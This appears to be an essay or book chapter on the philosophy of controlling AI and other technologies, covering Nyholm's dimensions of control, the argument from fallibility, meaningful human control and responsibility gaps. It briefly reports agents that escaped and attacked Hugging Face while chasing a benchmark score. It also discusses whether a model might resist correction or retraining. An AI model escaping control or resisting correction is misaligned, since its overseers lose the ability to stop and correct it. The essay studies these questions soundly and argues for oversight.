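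Some technologies can't be rolled back after release. If a company publishes the weights of an AI model, it can't recall the copies that other people have made. An organism engineered to spread through a wild population might spread from even a small outdoor trial. Stored earlier versions don't help in such cases, so people have to rely on contained tests and forecasts, even though a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is in use. The less they can undo, the stronger the evidence they should want before release, and sometimes they should decide not to release the technology.

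The contraceptive pill is a difficult case for reversibility. A woman can stop taking it whenever she likes, but withdrawing it from the market in 1976 wouldn't have restored the sexual morality of 1963. The people deciding whether to withdraw it would also have judged it partly by values it had helped to spread.

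## What control is and when it is good

Nyholm observes that control in general can be more or less direct and more or less robust, and that it has several dimensions. The power to stop something is only one part of controlling it. For example, a woman can stop taking the birth control pill whenever she likes, but she may not know how it works or notice that it has raised her blood pressure.

A driver controls a car's direction fairly directly by turning the wheel, while a passenger with an obliging chauffeur controls it indirectly by asking. Similarly, people can raise an arm at will, but they can only influence their mood indirectly, perhaps by listening to jazz or going for a run. Direct control isn't always better. Nyholm borrows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order. If a passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, it may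 stop immediately and cause a major crash.

Control is robust if people keep it when circumstances change. A skilled driver can handle a car in heavy rain or when tired, but a poor driver may not. Petrov's control in 1983 was not very robust if it depended on who was on duty.

### Five dimensions of control

Nyholm lists five dimensions and allows that there may be others:

- fit, or whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions;
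- understanding, or how well one knows how it works;
- monitoring, or whether one can observe what it is doing;
- intervention, or how precisely, easily and often one can steer it;
- change, or whether one can alter it or stop it altogether.

Someone who had all of these in full, in every circumstance, would have maximum control. More often, people have some of each and share them with others.

The table gives rough scores for three machines. The car with driver assistance steers and keeps its distance by itself while the driver watches the road. The AI agent works on a company's accounts overnight.

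| | Ordinary car | Car with driver assistance | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | High: it goes where the driver steers | High on most roads, but it may brake for a shadow | Medium: it usually does what the company wants, but may follow only the letter of a task |
| Understanding | Medium: few drivers could explain a gearbox, but they know what the pedals do | Low to medium: the driver doesn't know what the cameras will miss | Low: even its developer can't explain many of its choices |
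| Monitoring | High: the driver sees the road and feels the car respond | Medium: the driver can watch, but has little to do and may stop looking | Low: it keeps a log, but nobody reads it until morning |
| Intervention | High: steering is immediate and precise | High for an alert driver, who can take over | Low: everyone is asleep, and it may already have made payments |
| Change | High: the driver can stop, and a mechanic can alter the car | Medium: the driver can switch the system off, but the manufacturer writes the software | Medium: the company can switch it off, but only the developer can retrain it |

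The company could improve the agent's scores by making it ask before every payment. But then someone would have to stay up all night to answer, which the company bought the agent to avoid.

A low score on one dimension can make a high score on another worthless, so adding the scores up would be a mistake. For example, the off switch in Wiener's bottle factory was useless without monitoring. Driver assistance also both increases and reduces robustness. It may keep a tired driver in lane, but it may fail when snow covers the road markings.

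Because fit is on the list, an airbag counts as giving the people in a car some control over a crash just by doing what they want. That is a reasonable way to use the word "control", but a technology can fit someone's wishes without being aligned, as the secret police's wiretapping network does.

### The control paradox

People often hand a task to a machine to gain more control over how it turns out. In *The Control Paradox*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2020) points out that the same technologies cause understandable fears that machines are taking control away. He writes, "In order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it" (quoted in van de Poel and Sand, 2023, *Responsibility beyond control*). He thinks that software is better than people at controlling many things, so people who care about control should leave those things to software.

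Suppose a woman with diabetes gets a pump that measures her blood sugar and adjusts her insulin automatically. Her blood sugar stays in the healthy range for more of the day than when she injected herself, but she no longer decides on each dose. She has gained one kind of control, over the result, and lost another, over the process. She may be right to make this exchange.

Di Nucci thinks that delegation normally increases control, and that people overlook this because they are biased towards direct, conscious control. His example in GAEI's *Are drones out of control?* is his bicycle, which he had left locked in a courtyard. The lock protected it better than he could have by watching it, and he was able to work in the meantime.

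Someone who locks a bicycle gives up very little control, because he knows roughly how the lock works, can see whether it is shut and has the key. A woman who uses an automated insulin pump gives up more, since a faulty sensor could make the pump deliver too much insulin while she is asleep. Delegating to a machine gives people more control on balance only if its better results outweigh their reduced ability to notice and correct its failures. This is often hard to judge for an AI agent that can surprise its own developer.

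Di Nucci (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, concludes that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear robots, but that someone still has to work out the limits of sustainable delegation to them. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, similarly holds that whether it is wise or reckless to delegate work to an AI agent depends largely on the task and the controls.

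Van de Poel and Sand are more worried about the paradox because people commonly assume that nobody can be responsible for what they can't control. If new technologies create risks that nobody controls, it might seem that nobody has to deal with those risks.

They reply that taking care of something in future requires less control than one might think. The director of a bus company is responsible for getting passengers to their destinations safely. She doesn't drive the buses, and nobody expects her to be able to prevent a terrorist attack. But she needs to know of a process that keeps passengers safe in normal circumstances, such as hiring qualified drivers and having the buses inspected. She also has to check that the process is working and step in when it isn't. People can have this kind of indirect control over machines as well as employees.

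Van de Poel and Sand also argue that responsibility can come before control. They imagine a woman who is upset about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood but has no power to lower the speed limit or install traffic lights. Other people could not reasonably hold her responsible for making the streets safe. But she can take on that responsibility herself if she reasonably believes she can gain the control she needs, perhaps by organizing her neighbours or getting elected to the city council.

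This is a good answer to people who use their lack of control as an excuse for doing nothing. It is less helpful when nobody could gain that control. Van de Poel and Sand compare taking responsibility to making a promise, and people shouldn't make promises they can't keep. It also matters that the woman didn't create the traffic. A company that releases a system it can't control and promises to learn to control it later deserves less credit, because it could have waited.

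Trying to gain control can also create new risks. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counter global warming. It might give humanity more control over the climate, but it might also have effects that nobody can control. People could try to control those effects too, but they might have to keep doing this endlessly, and one of the new risks might be unacceptable.

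### Whether an aligned system needs controlling

Control can be worth having even over a machine that always serves the right values, because people may not know that it does. Nobody can yet verify that an AI system's values are good, since it may behave well in tests for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. If people could be sure of a machine's values, control might seem pointless, because at best they would leave the machine alone and at worst they would interfere and spoil its work.

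According to the argument from fallibility, people should stay in control of a system until they can check whether its values are good. If the values turn out to be bad, people who can still correct the system may be able to limit the damage. They usually lose little by keeping it correctable if its values are good.

Suppose 90 AI systems have good values and 10 have bad ones, and nobody can tell which are which. Each bad system will do 100 units of harm unless people stop it. The good systems will do no harm themselves, but people who control them will sometimes overrule them by mistake, which does one unit of harm per system.

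| | Harm that control prevents | Harm that control causes |
|---|---|---|
| People stop half of the bad systems | 500 | 90 |
| People stop 5% of the bad systems | 50 | 90 |
| People stop half of the bad systems, but one in ten good systems has a controller who uses it to do 100 units of harm | 500 | 981 |

In the first case, control is clearly worth having, even though nine systems in ten didn't need it. The argument therefore doesn't assume that AI systems are likely to be bad. It does assume that people can recognize bad behaviour in time, and in the second case they usually can't, so their mistaken interventions do more harm than their correct ones prevent. (If a bad system could do 10,000 units of harm, control would be worthwhile even then.)

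Claude's constitution ranks not undermining human oversight above the model's other values for much the same reason, since current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. But Anthropic tries to teach the model this priority too, and the model might learn it badly. So anyone who accepts the argument from fallibility should also want some control that doesn't depend on the system's cooperation. Nyholm describes a crude example of such control from 2021, when Elon Musk presented plans for a humanoid robot, the Tesla Bot. Musk promised that it would be friendly, but also that people would be able to overpower it or run away from it.

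The third row of the table represents the reply that control in bad hands is dangerous too. People are fallible as well, and nobody can verify the values of whoever controls a system. Di Nucci's view of drones illustrates this. He thinks they generally give armed forces more control over a mission, and that the trouble is what this makes politically acceptable. The Obama administration reported that American strikes from 2009 to 2015, including some by manned aircraft, killed 2,372 to 2,581 enemy combatants and 64 to 116 civilians. Other estimates put the civilian deaths as high as 800. Di Nucci thinks many of these people would have lived if the United States had not had armed drones.

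Companies hold much of the control over AI. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* criticizes how the choices and rivalries of a few private technology firms increasingly shape debates about matters such as national security. Even if a company is right that its model needs human oversight, it should not necessarily be the only one to provide it.

The argument from fallibility still holds, because the reply is mostly about a different power. The argument supports keeping the power to stop a system and correct its faults, while the danger of misuse comes mainly from the power to direct the system towards new ends. A corrupt official who could switch off the wiretapping network but not choose its targets could do no worse than stop the wiretapping. So it makes sense to give more people the power to stop a system than the power to direct it. There are exceptions, such as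 a hospital ventilator, which a malicious person could switch off to kill a patient. Correcting a system also involves some power to direct it, so people need to check each other's corrections.

Even if someone found a way to verify a system's values, and they were perfect, people might still have a reason to want some control, though they would no longer need it to protect themselves from the system's mistakes. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum counts control over one's environment, including the right to take part in politics, among ten capabilities that belong to a good and dignified life. If a flawless machine ran a town without consulting anyone, the residents would get excellent bus services but lose their say in how they lived together. They lose nothing comparable when an airbag inflates without their input. One could object that a machine with perfect values would consult the residents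 because their having a say is valuable, but it would then be giving them back some control.

### The new control problem

Nyholm's "new control problem" is to work out when keeping complete control of machines is unambiguously good. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. Controlling another person is bad in itself.
2. Controlling oneself is good, perhaps in itself.
3. Some machines might be persons or represent them, while others are more like extensions of the people who use them.
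4. So whether controlling a machine is good or bad in itself depends on which of these it resembles.

Nyholm restricts the first premise to mature moral agents, since controlling a child or an animal can be good. Slavery is the extreme case of controlling a mature moral agent. Even a slave whose master never gave a cruel order would be unfree, and most people regard that as bad whatever its effects.

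To support the second premise, Nyholm cites the Stoics, who valued self-control as part of virtue, and Kant, who thought it seemed to be part of a person's inner worth. But Kant considered self-control unconditionally good only when combined with a good will, since a self-controlled poisoner is worse than an impulsive one. Nyholm suggests that organizations can also exercise self-control by keeping the AI systems they use under control, and that this can be admirable in itself. However, the secret police have a lot of organizational self-control, and theirs is not admirable.

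The argument depends mostly on its third premise. People who use an AI system to pursue their own goals can see themselves as acting through it, and Nyholm compares losing control of such a system to getting drunk and losing control of a car. In both cases people fail to control part of their own agency. But the fact that a system pursues its user's goals can't be enough to make controlling it a form of self-control. An employer who controls every detail of an employee's conduct isn't exercising self-control, even if the employee spends all day pursuing the employer's goals. The difference is presumably that the employee has interests of her own. If so, classifying a machine requires asking whether it has interests too.

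If a machine turned out to be a person, its owners would face what Nyholm calls a control dilemma: keeping control of it would be wrong, but giving up control might be unsafe. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds. He worries more about robots that merely represent people, and recommends not making robots humanoid without a strong reason. One possible exception is Kaspar, a robot that therapists use experimentally with autistic children. Another solution would be to control humanoid robots in a way that acknowledges that treating a human being like that would be wrong.

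An obvious objection is that machines are only tools, and controlling a tool such as a hammer neither wrongs it nor makes anyone more virtuous. Nyholm accepts this for AI systems that are pure tools, for which control is typically useful and losing it is typically risky. The objection seems right about cars and insulin pumps. But calling something a tool may describe only how people use it, and slaveholders used people as tools. To show that an AI system is only a tool, one would have to show that it has no interests that its users could harm.

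### The dispute over model welfare

In 2026, two AI companies disagreed publicly about this. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced new rules that took effect on 12 November, including one on abusive behaviour towards its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" but said it would enforce the ban only in extreme cases, when users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction and testing are exempt. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users it suspects of breaking its rules, or to restrict or end their access.

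Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, had already attacked the thinking behind such measures. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he holds that AIs are not conscious and must not learn to act as though they were. Claude's constitution treats it as an open question whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. Suleyman thinks that a system trained on such a text will come to act as if entitled to freedoms and rights, and that controlling it "may well be impossible". In December, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported that he answered "No. Not while I'm around" when an interviewer asked whether Microsoft might adopt a similar policy.

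One of Suleyman's criticisms is clearly right. If a company trains a model on a text that expresses uncertainty about the model's moral status, the model's own expressions of uncertainty are no evidence that it has moral status. But denials are no evidence that it lacks moral status either, because a model that had learned to call itself a mere tool would do so whether or not it was one.

Suleyman's evidence that concern for welfare endangers control is weaker. He points to the agents that broke out and attacked Hugging Face, and asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed people were violating their rights. But the agents were only trying to get a high benchmark score. According to Suleyman, one was even told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". An agent preoccupied with its own welfare would hardly behave this way. The incident shows that systems can escape control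 without believing they have rights, but not whether such a belief would make matters worse.

Raising the question of an AI system's moral status in its training might make it less willing to accept human control, because a system that thought its developers were mistreating it would have a reason to resist them that other systems lack. Claude's training could encourage both resistance and acceptance, since the document that raises the question of its moral status also includes an instruction not to undermine oversight. Researchers could find out how much the passages on moral status matter by training one model without them and comparing how readily it and a model trained on the full document accept correction.

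The ban on cruelty, by contrast, restricts users rather than Anthropic. The company can still monitor, retrain or switch off its models.

Suleyman also objects that Anthropic tells Claude to act as a conscientious objector and push back when necessary, which he calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. But a conscientious objector refuses to take part and doesn't sabotage the army. A model that refuses an order does less of what its controller wants, but the controller can still stop it or retrain it. Such refusals also offer some protection against the misuse of control, because a model that won't help persecute people is less useful to a secret police force.

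Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems could have interests. Suleyman states flatly that they feel nothing, but he also concedes that the science of consciousness is unsettled and that consciousness is only "very likely" biological. Leaving welfare out of a model's training wrongs nobody if he is right. If he is wrong, training a model never to consider its own interests may make it easier to control, but that does not justify the training any more than it would justify a slaveholder raising slaves to think they had no rights.

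## Meaningful human control: the tracking and tracing conditions

Nyholm's dimensions describe how much control people have over a machine, but not how much is enough. One standard is that people need enough control for it to be fair to hold someone responsible for what the machine does. This idea underlies meaningful human control, a phrase that became popular in debates about autonomous weapons. Under meaningful human control, a system responds to human reasons and some human is responsible for what it does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the concept the philosophical account that much later work builds on.

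### Why a person in the loop is not enough

A simpler standard is that a person should be "in the loop", so that the machine can't act without someone's involvement, but this doesn't guarantee that the person has meaningful control. Suppose a signaller at a level crossing with automatic barriers has to press "confirm" before a train may pass. If all he sees is a green light, he will press the button whenever the light comes on, and his involvement adds nothing. With a camera he could spot a stalled car, but not if he has two seconds to look at eight screens. Even with plenty of time, he can't prevent a collision if his button keeps the barriers down but can't stop the train.

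Every version has a human in the loop, the signaller, but it would be unfair to blame him for a collision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that the law partly reflects this. A company may owe damages simply because it caused harm, but criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A railway could declare the signaller responsible for every accident, but a court might not convict him.

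### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a better standard in the philosophy of free will, where philosophers have long debated what kind of control over our actions makes us responsible for them. Some think responsibility requires a special power to escape the causes that act on us. If so, it's hard to see how anyone could stay responsible for a decision after passing it to a machine, which has no such power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start instead from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, as long as they have the right kind of control.

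John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called this guidance control in a book of 1998. Their theory concerns the mechanism behind an action, meaning the process that leads a person to act. A person has guidance control if the mechanism is:

- moderately reasons-responsive, so that in a wide enough range of circumstances it would recognize strong reasons to act differently and lead the person to act on them;
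- the person's own.

An agoraphobic man who sees someone in trouble in the street may agree that he ought to go out and help but be unable to. His mechanism doesn't respond to a reason he recognizes. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism someone else put there.

People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They have to see, on the basis of evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for this. Someone who chooses to settle an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for that mechanism and can't blame the coin.

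The coin is also an example of a mechanism that lies partly outside a person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly treat autonomous systems as part of the mechanism through which people act. They mention theories on which the human mind extends into objects, but their argument seems to need only the weaker idea that people can act through things.

### Tracking

It is less obvious how a machine could respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which deals with people who are right by luck. Suppose a woman is watching a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win against Nadal. She makes coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that he is the champion. But rain had stopped play while she was away, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final between the same players. Play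 later resumed, and Federer won. Her belief was true and she had good grounds for it, but she didn't know that he had won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

According to Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the truth, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature. This takes two subjunctive conditionals, which are statements about what would happen if things were different:

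- if the belief were false, the person wouldn't hold it;
- if it were true, even in somewhat different circumstances, the person would hold it.

The tracking condition requires a system under meaningful human control to respond to both the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if either changed. A weapon system, for example, should register children at a target if they are there and not otherwise, and it should stop if the people behind it have reason to call off the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that this responsiveness should be demonstrable and verifiable, however many devices stand between a person and the result.

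They illustrate the condition with a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It did so very well, but only by checking the background for snow, which was common in the wolf photos and absent from the husky photos. Suppose it got 100 test photos right, 50 of wolves in snow and 50 of huskies on grass. The table shows what it would do with other photos.

| | In snow | On grass |
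|---|---|---|
| Wolf | "Wolf" (right) | "Husky" (wrong) |
| Husky | "Wolf" (wrong) | "Husky" (right) |

The test covered only the top left and bottom right cells. If each animal were as likely to appear on grass as in snow, the program would be right half the time. A farmer who used it to protect his sheep would get an alarm about every husky in winter and no warning of wolves in summer. Because the program doesn't track the animals, it can't track the farmer's reason for using it.

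The Soviet warning system of 1983 had a similar fault, since it responded to sunlight as well as to missiles. Petrov corrected its error, but it's doubtful that he was tracking the truth either. He distrusted the alert partly because it showed only five missiles, so if the United States had launched five, he might well have reported a malfunction too.

No system tracks perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that designers have to set a threshold for tracking that suits the system's purpose, such as by making a robot in a hospital more sensitive to signs of distress than one in a shop. People can also improve tracking without changing the machine. A car that can't cope with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

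### Tracing

A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may be unable to respond to reasons at the time. We still blame him, because he was sober when he started drinking and knew he would be driving home. Philosophers say his responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. Responsibility can also trace back to another person. If someone had slipped a drug into his tea, that person would be to blame.

With an autonomous system, the earlier choices usually belong to many people. Modern airliners carry systems that swerve to avoid other aircraft, and in a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to them. She has no time then to check whether the system is right, so she is responsible mostly for making sure beforehand that the equipment will let her do what she ought to do. But she can't inspect everything herself and has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them was careless,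 responsibility for a crash may trace back past her to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult for users.

The tracing condition is that what the system does can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands or is in a position to understand:

- what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
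- that other people may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

One person has to meet both requirements. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have the necessary understanding, but no single person is in a position to act on all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed.

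The condition is still rather easy to meet. A junior engineer who thoroughly understands a system and feels responsible for it would satisfy the wording, even if her managers ignore everything she says and her understanding therefore protects nobody.

### Control without an operator, and control for bad ends

On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control while nobody is operating it. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control even if no one takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control something from a distance in space and time. But they doubt that the existing procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge, among other things, how accurate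 the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that place, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

An airbag, for example, seems to be under meaningful human control. It inflates in a crash but not when the car hits a pothole, which is what the people in the car have reason to want, and the engineers who understand it can answer for its faults.

A system can also be under meaningful human control while serving bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon meets both conditions, since it responds to her reasons and she understands what she is doing. The secret police's wiretapping network would qualify too. This seems right for assigning blame, because a commander shouldn't escape responsibility for a war crime by choosing a weapon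 that can't comply with the law.

### Near and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for what they do, and a machine may respond to only some of them. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore arrange reasons on a proximity scale. Near ("proximal") reasons are close to the action, such as the intention to brake now. Distant ("distal") reasons are more general and usually further away in time, such as the plan to get home safely. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) explains that distant reasons concern why a system adopts a strategy, and near reasons how it carries the strategy out. Near and distant reasons often come from different people. A driver supplies the near reasons, while society supplies distant ones in the form of values and norms.

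Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to dual-mode cars, which can drive themselves part of the time. In 2016, a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, mistook a large white lorry for the sky. The car would have slowed if he had braked, so it tracked his near reasons well. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car didn't respond to that aim. It didn't recognize the lorry, nor did it detect that he wasn't ready to take over. If it had detected this, it could have slowed down and stopped at the roadside.

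So more human intervention doesn't always mean more meaningful control. A car that can overrule a driver's mistake may track the driver's reasons better than one that obeys every press of the pedal.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent declines meetings on her behalf, each time for a decent reason, such as a full slot. After a week, most of the people it has turned away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal was clearly a mistake, but she considers mentoring students an important part of her job. Baum and colleagues want people to write down such commitments before an agent starts work.

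Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch one possible policy for conflicting reasons, in which a more distant reason overrides a nearer one. In their example, a tired driver tries to pass the scene of an accident, but his car pulls over and makes him help because the law requires it. However, distance seems a poor guide to importance. If a passenger on the way to the airport has chest pains and wants to go to hospital, that near reason should override her plan for the day. One could save the rule by pointing to a more distant reason behind her request, her wish to stay alive, but that would mean ranking the reasons by importance.

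### Four properties for engineers

An engineer can't work out what to build from either condition alone. Calvert thinks the concept still gives too little explicit guidance for practical use, and that people have interpreted it in increasingly different ways. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to provide that guidance with four properties that designers can work towards. They illustrate the properties with a self-driving car that needs a driver's supervision and a program that scores video interviews by job candidates' words, tone of voice and facial expressions. The failures in the table adapt and extend their examples.

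| Property | How a car might lack it | How a hiring program might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain, which the system stays within | Nobody decided whether it should drive itself past a school at home time | Nobody asked whether it should judge people by their faces |
| Compatible representations | The driver and the car each treat the other as being in charge | It scores "teamwork" by how much people smile, but the employer means something else |
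| Ability and authority that match responsibility | It warns the driver a second before impact | A manager signs off its list but can't examine the scores |
| Links between human decisions and the system's actions | Nobody can find out who approved the faulty software | Nobody recorded who set the pass mark, or why |

The moral domain extends an idea from the car industry, where engineers specify the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers also to specify where it ought to operate. People can use a hammer as a weapon, but they ought to use it on nails. Doing so may lead designers to decide not to use AI for a task at all.

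"Representations" here are people's and machines' models of the task, their surroundings and each other's limits. These models don't have to be identical, but they have to be compatible enough for people and machines to cooperate.

The requirement about ability and authority comes down to an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. The signaller with the green light is responsible for the crossing and has the authority to hold a train, but he cannot tell when he should. The junior engineer can tell, but has no authority to hold one. This principle therefore rules out a case that the tracing condition allows.

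The links have to run in both directions. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and people should be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition, but they want tracing to be open to inspection.

They consider the properties necessary but not sufficient. A system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, but having all of them to some extent may not be enough, and how much is enough depends on the case. The list is a proposal they reached by discussing what tracking and tracing would require, and someone still has to test whether systems built to it are easier to control.

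### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition is ambiguous, because "reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person acts on. A normative reason is one that really counts in favour of an action. A woman who carries an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to do so, but no normative reason.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, whose argument Baum and colleagues discuss, thinks that a system under meaningful human control has to track normative reasons. He bases this view on guidance control. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason, the desire for the drug, so responding to motivating reasons can't be what makes people responsible. The addict lacks the ability to act on the good reasons for stopping.

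This is persuasive, but it seems to undermine the verdict about the war crime. A weapon that ignores the reasons against killing civilians doesn't track normative reasons, so it would not be under meaningful human control, even though the commander is plainly to blame.

The best response is probably that guidance control is a capacity. A murderer is responsible because he could have responded to the reasons against murder, even though he didn't. The system had a similar capacity, because it includes the commander as well as the weapon, and she could have recognized that the attack was wrong and called it off. But if having the capacity is enough, tracking is less demanding than the comparison with a thermometer suggests.

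Veluwenkamp's other objection concerns reasons that bind everyone. A child on the railway line is a reason to stop the train for the driver, the signaller, the designer of the brakes and any passer-by who can reach an alarm. If the train stops, the system has tracked a reason that belongs to none of them in particular. Moral theories such as classical utilitarianism treat all moral reasons as binding everyone in this way. On these theories, identifying whose reasons a system tracks doesn't help to show who controls it, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had hoped it would.

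Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from people's roles. The research leader has a duty to protect unpublished manuscripts because she is a member of her institution, and a duty to make time for students because she supervises them. Even if those duties rest on reasons that bind everyone, they enter the agent's instructions through her roles, so the agent tracks her reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits their account to cases where somebody has such a role.

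The reply helps decide which reasons a system should track, but it shows at most whose job something was. The signaller's role gives him a duty to keep people off the line. A system that stops for the child tracks that duty, even if the signaller sees only a green light and could have done nothing himself. The driver has much the same duty, so roles may not single out one person either.

Baum and colleagues also hold that a person must answer for what an AI agent does because she could have taken precautions earlier. This is a better basis for responsibility, but it falls under the tracing condition because it concerns what she could have done. Veluwenkamp prefers to let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible, and that seems right.

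### Reasons that run out or change

Even when it's clear whose reasons count, they may not favour a single action. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) argues that this is a problem for both the tracking and tracing conditions. Suppose that one job candidate is more experienced and another more inventive, and that neither is better overall. If a program always ranks one of them first, its ranking must depend on something other than the balance of reasons, perhaps a weight that nobody consciously chose. If the rejected candidate asks why, the employer has no good answer. The program could instead report that the reasons don't settle the matter and leave the choice to the employer, who could then take responsibility for it.

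People may also discover their reasons only as they go along. In *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), Cao objects that the usual tracking condition doesn't suit creative work, because it treats reasons as given in advance. An illustrator might ask an image generator for a cat in boots, notice that the cat looks lonely, and only then decide that the picture should be about loneliness, so no system could have tracked that reason at the start.

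Cao therefore proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking". The illustrator's reasons must be able to form and change as she works, she must be able to reflect on them and accept or reject them, and the changes must affect what happens next. She must also be able to take the picture in a direction the software didn't offer. Software that keeps producing what she liked before could fail this test even as it gets better at predicting her choices. Cao is concerned with authorship, not safety, but the same difficulty arises whenever a technology changes its users' values, as the contraceptive pill did.

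### Whether tracking is just alignment

Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, since a system solves it by identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and responding appropriately. If meaningful human control required only tracking, the control problem would be part of the alignment problem.

In a hypothetical case, an automatic dam releases water exactly when it should, and would do so in any weather. Its engineer understands it completely and accepts that people may blame her for any harm it does. But she has sealed the controls so that nobody, herself included, can direct, correct or stop it. The dam still satisfies the tracking condition, at least if the relevant reasons are normative, and it satisfies the wording of the tracing condition.

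Requiring systems to track motivating reasons would avoid this result, because the dam would then have to respond when people changed their minds. But it would also have to respond to their mistakes, and Veluwenkamp's argument about the addict would still stand.

A better solution is to require the power to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want this, since they write that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent bad outcomes, but their formal definition mentions only understanding. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that people also have the ability and authority to control the system. The dam's engineer gave these up when she sealed the controls. With that requirement, meaningful human control includes much of alignment but is not the same thing.

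The argument from fallibility applies to the engineer as well, even if she objects that nobody needs to intervene in a dam that always does the right thing. Someone who had watched the wolf program get all 100 photos right might have sealed its controls too.

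## Responsibility gaps and control gaps

The engineer who sealed the dam's controls can fairly be blamed for a flood, because she understood the dam and chose to seal them. When a machine keeps learning after its makers have sold it, there may be nobody in her position, and then the tracing condition fails. The result would be a responsibility gap, in which blame seems fitting but nobody can fairly be blamed. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist, and some would not object to them if they did.

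### Machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. A manual gives users control over a device by describing what it will do. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In some cases nobody is responsible and society bears the loss, as when a Mars rover falls into a hole in a sandstorm while a technician on Earth is steering it with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive.

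Matthias thought that learning machines would make blameless cases more common. He imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Nobody programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee what it will do.
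2. The makers and users of learning machines lack this control and foresight for some of what the machines do.
3. The machines can't be blamed either.
4. So for some of what learning machines do, no one can be blamed.

Matthias defended only the first two premises. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, defend the third. They think it is pointless to blame something that other people's reactions can't affect, and that current machines are like this. (Being affected isn't sufficient, since a dog feels pain but isn't morally responsible for knocking over a vase.)

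The second premise doesn't depend on anyone being careless. Matthias gives the example of elevators that learn by trial and error as traffic in the building changes, so they have to make some errors. Their manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it can't rule out that an executive will miss a meeting today because she waited half an hour on the 34th floor.

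But people can be to blame for a harm they didn't foresee in detail. Someone who throws bricks off a roof can be to blame for an injury without knowing whom they would hit. Sony might not have predicted the galloping, but it could have predicted that a robot free to change its gait would sometimes move too fast near children, and it could have limited the robot's speed. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the elevator company might be responsible for selling its product without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but much of the later debate is about it.

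### Weapons

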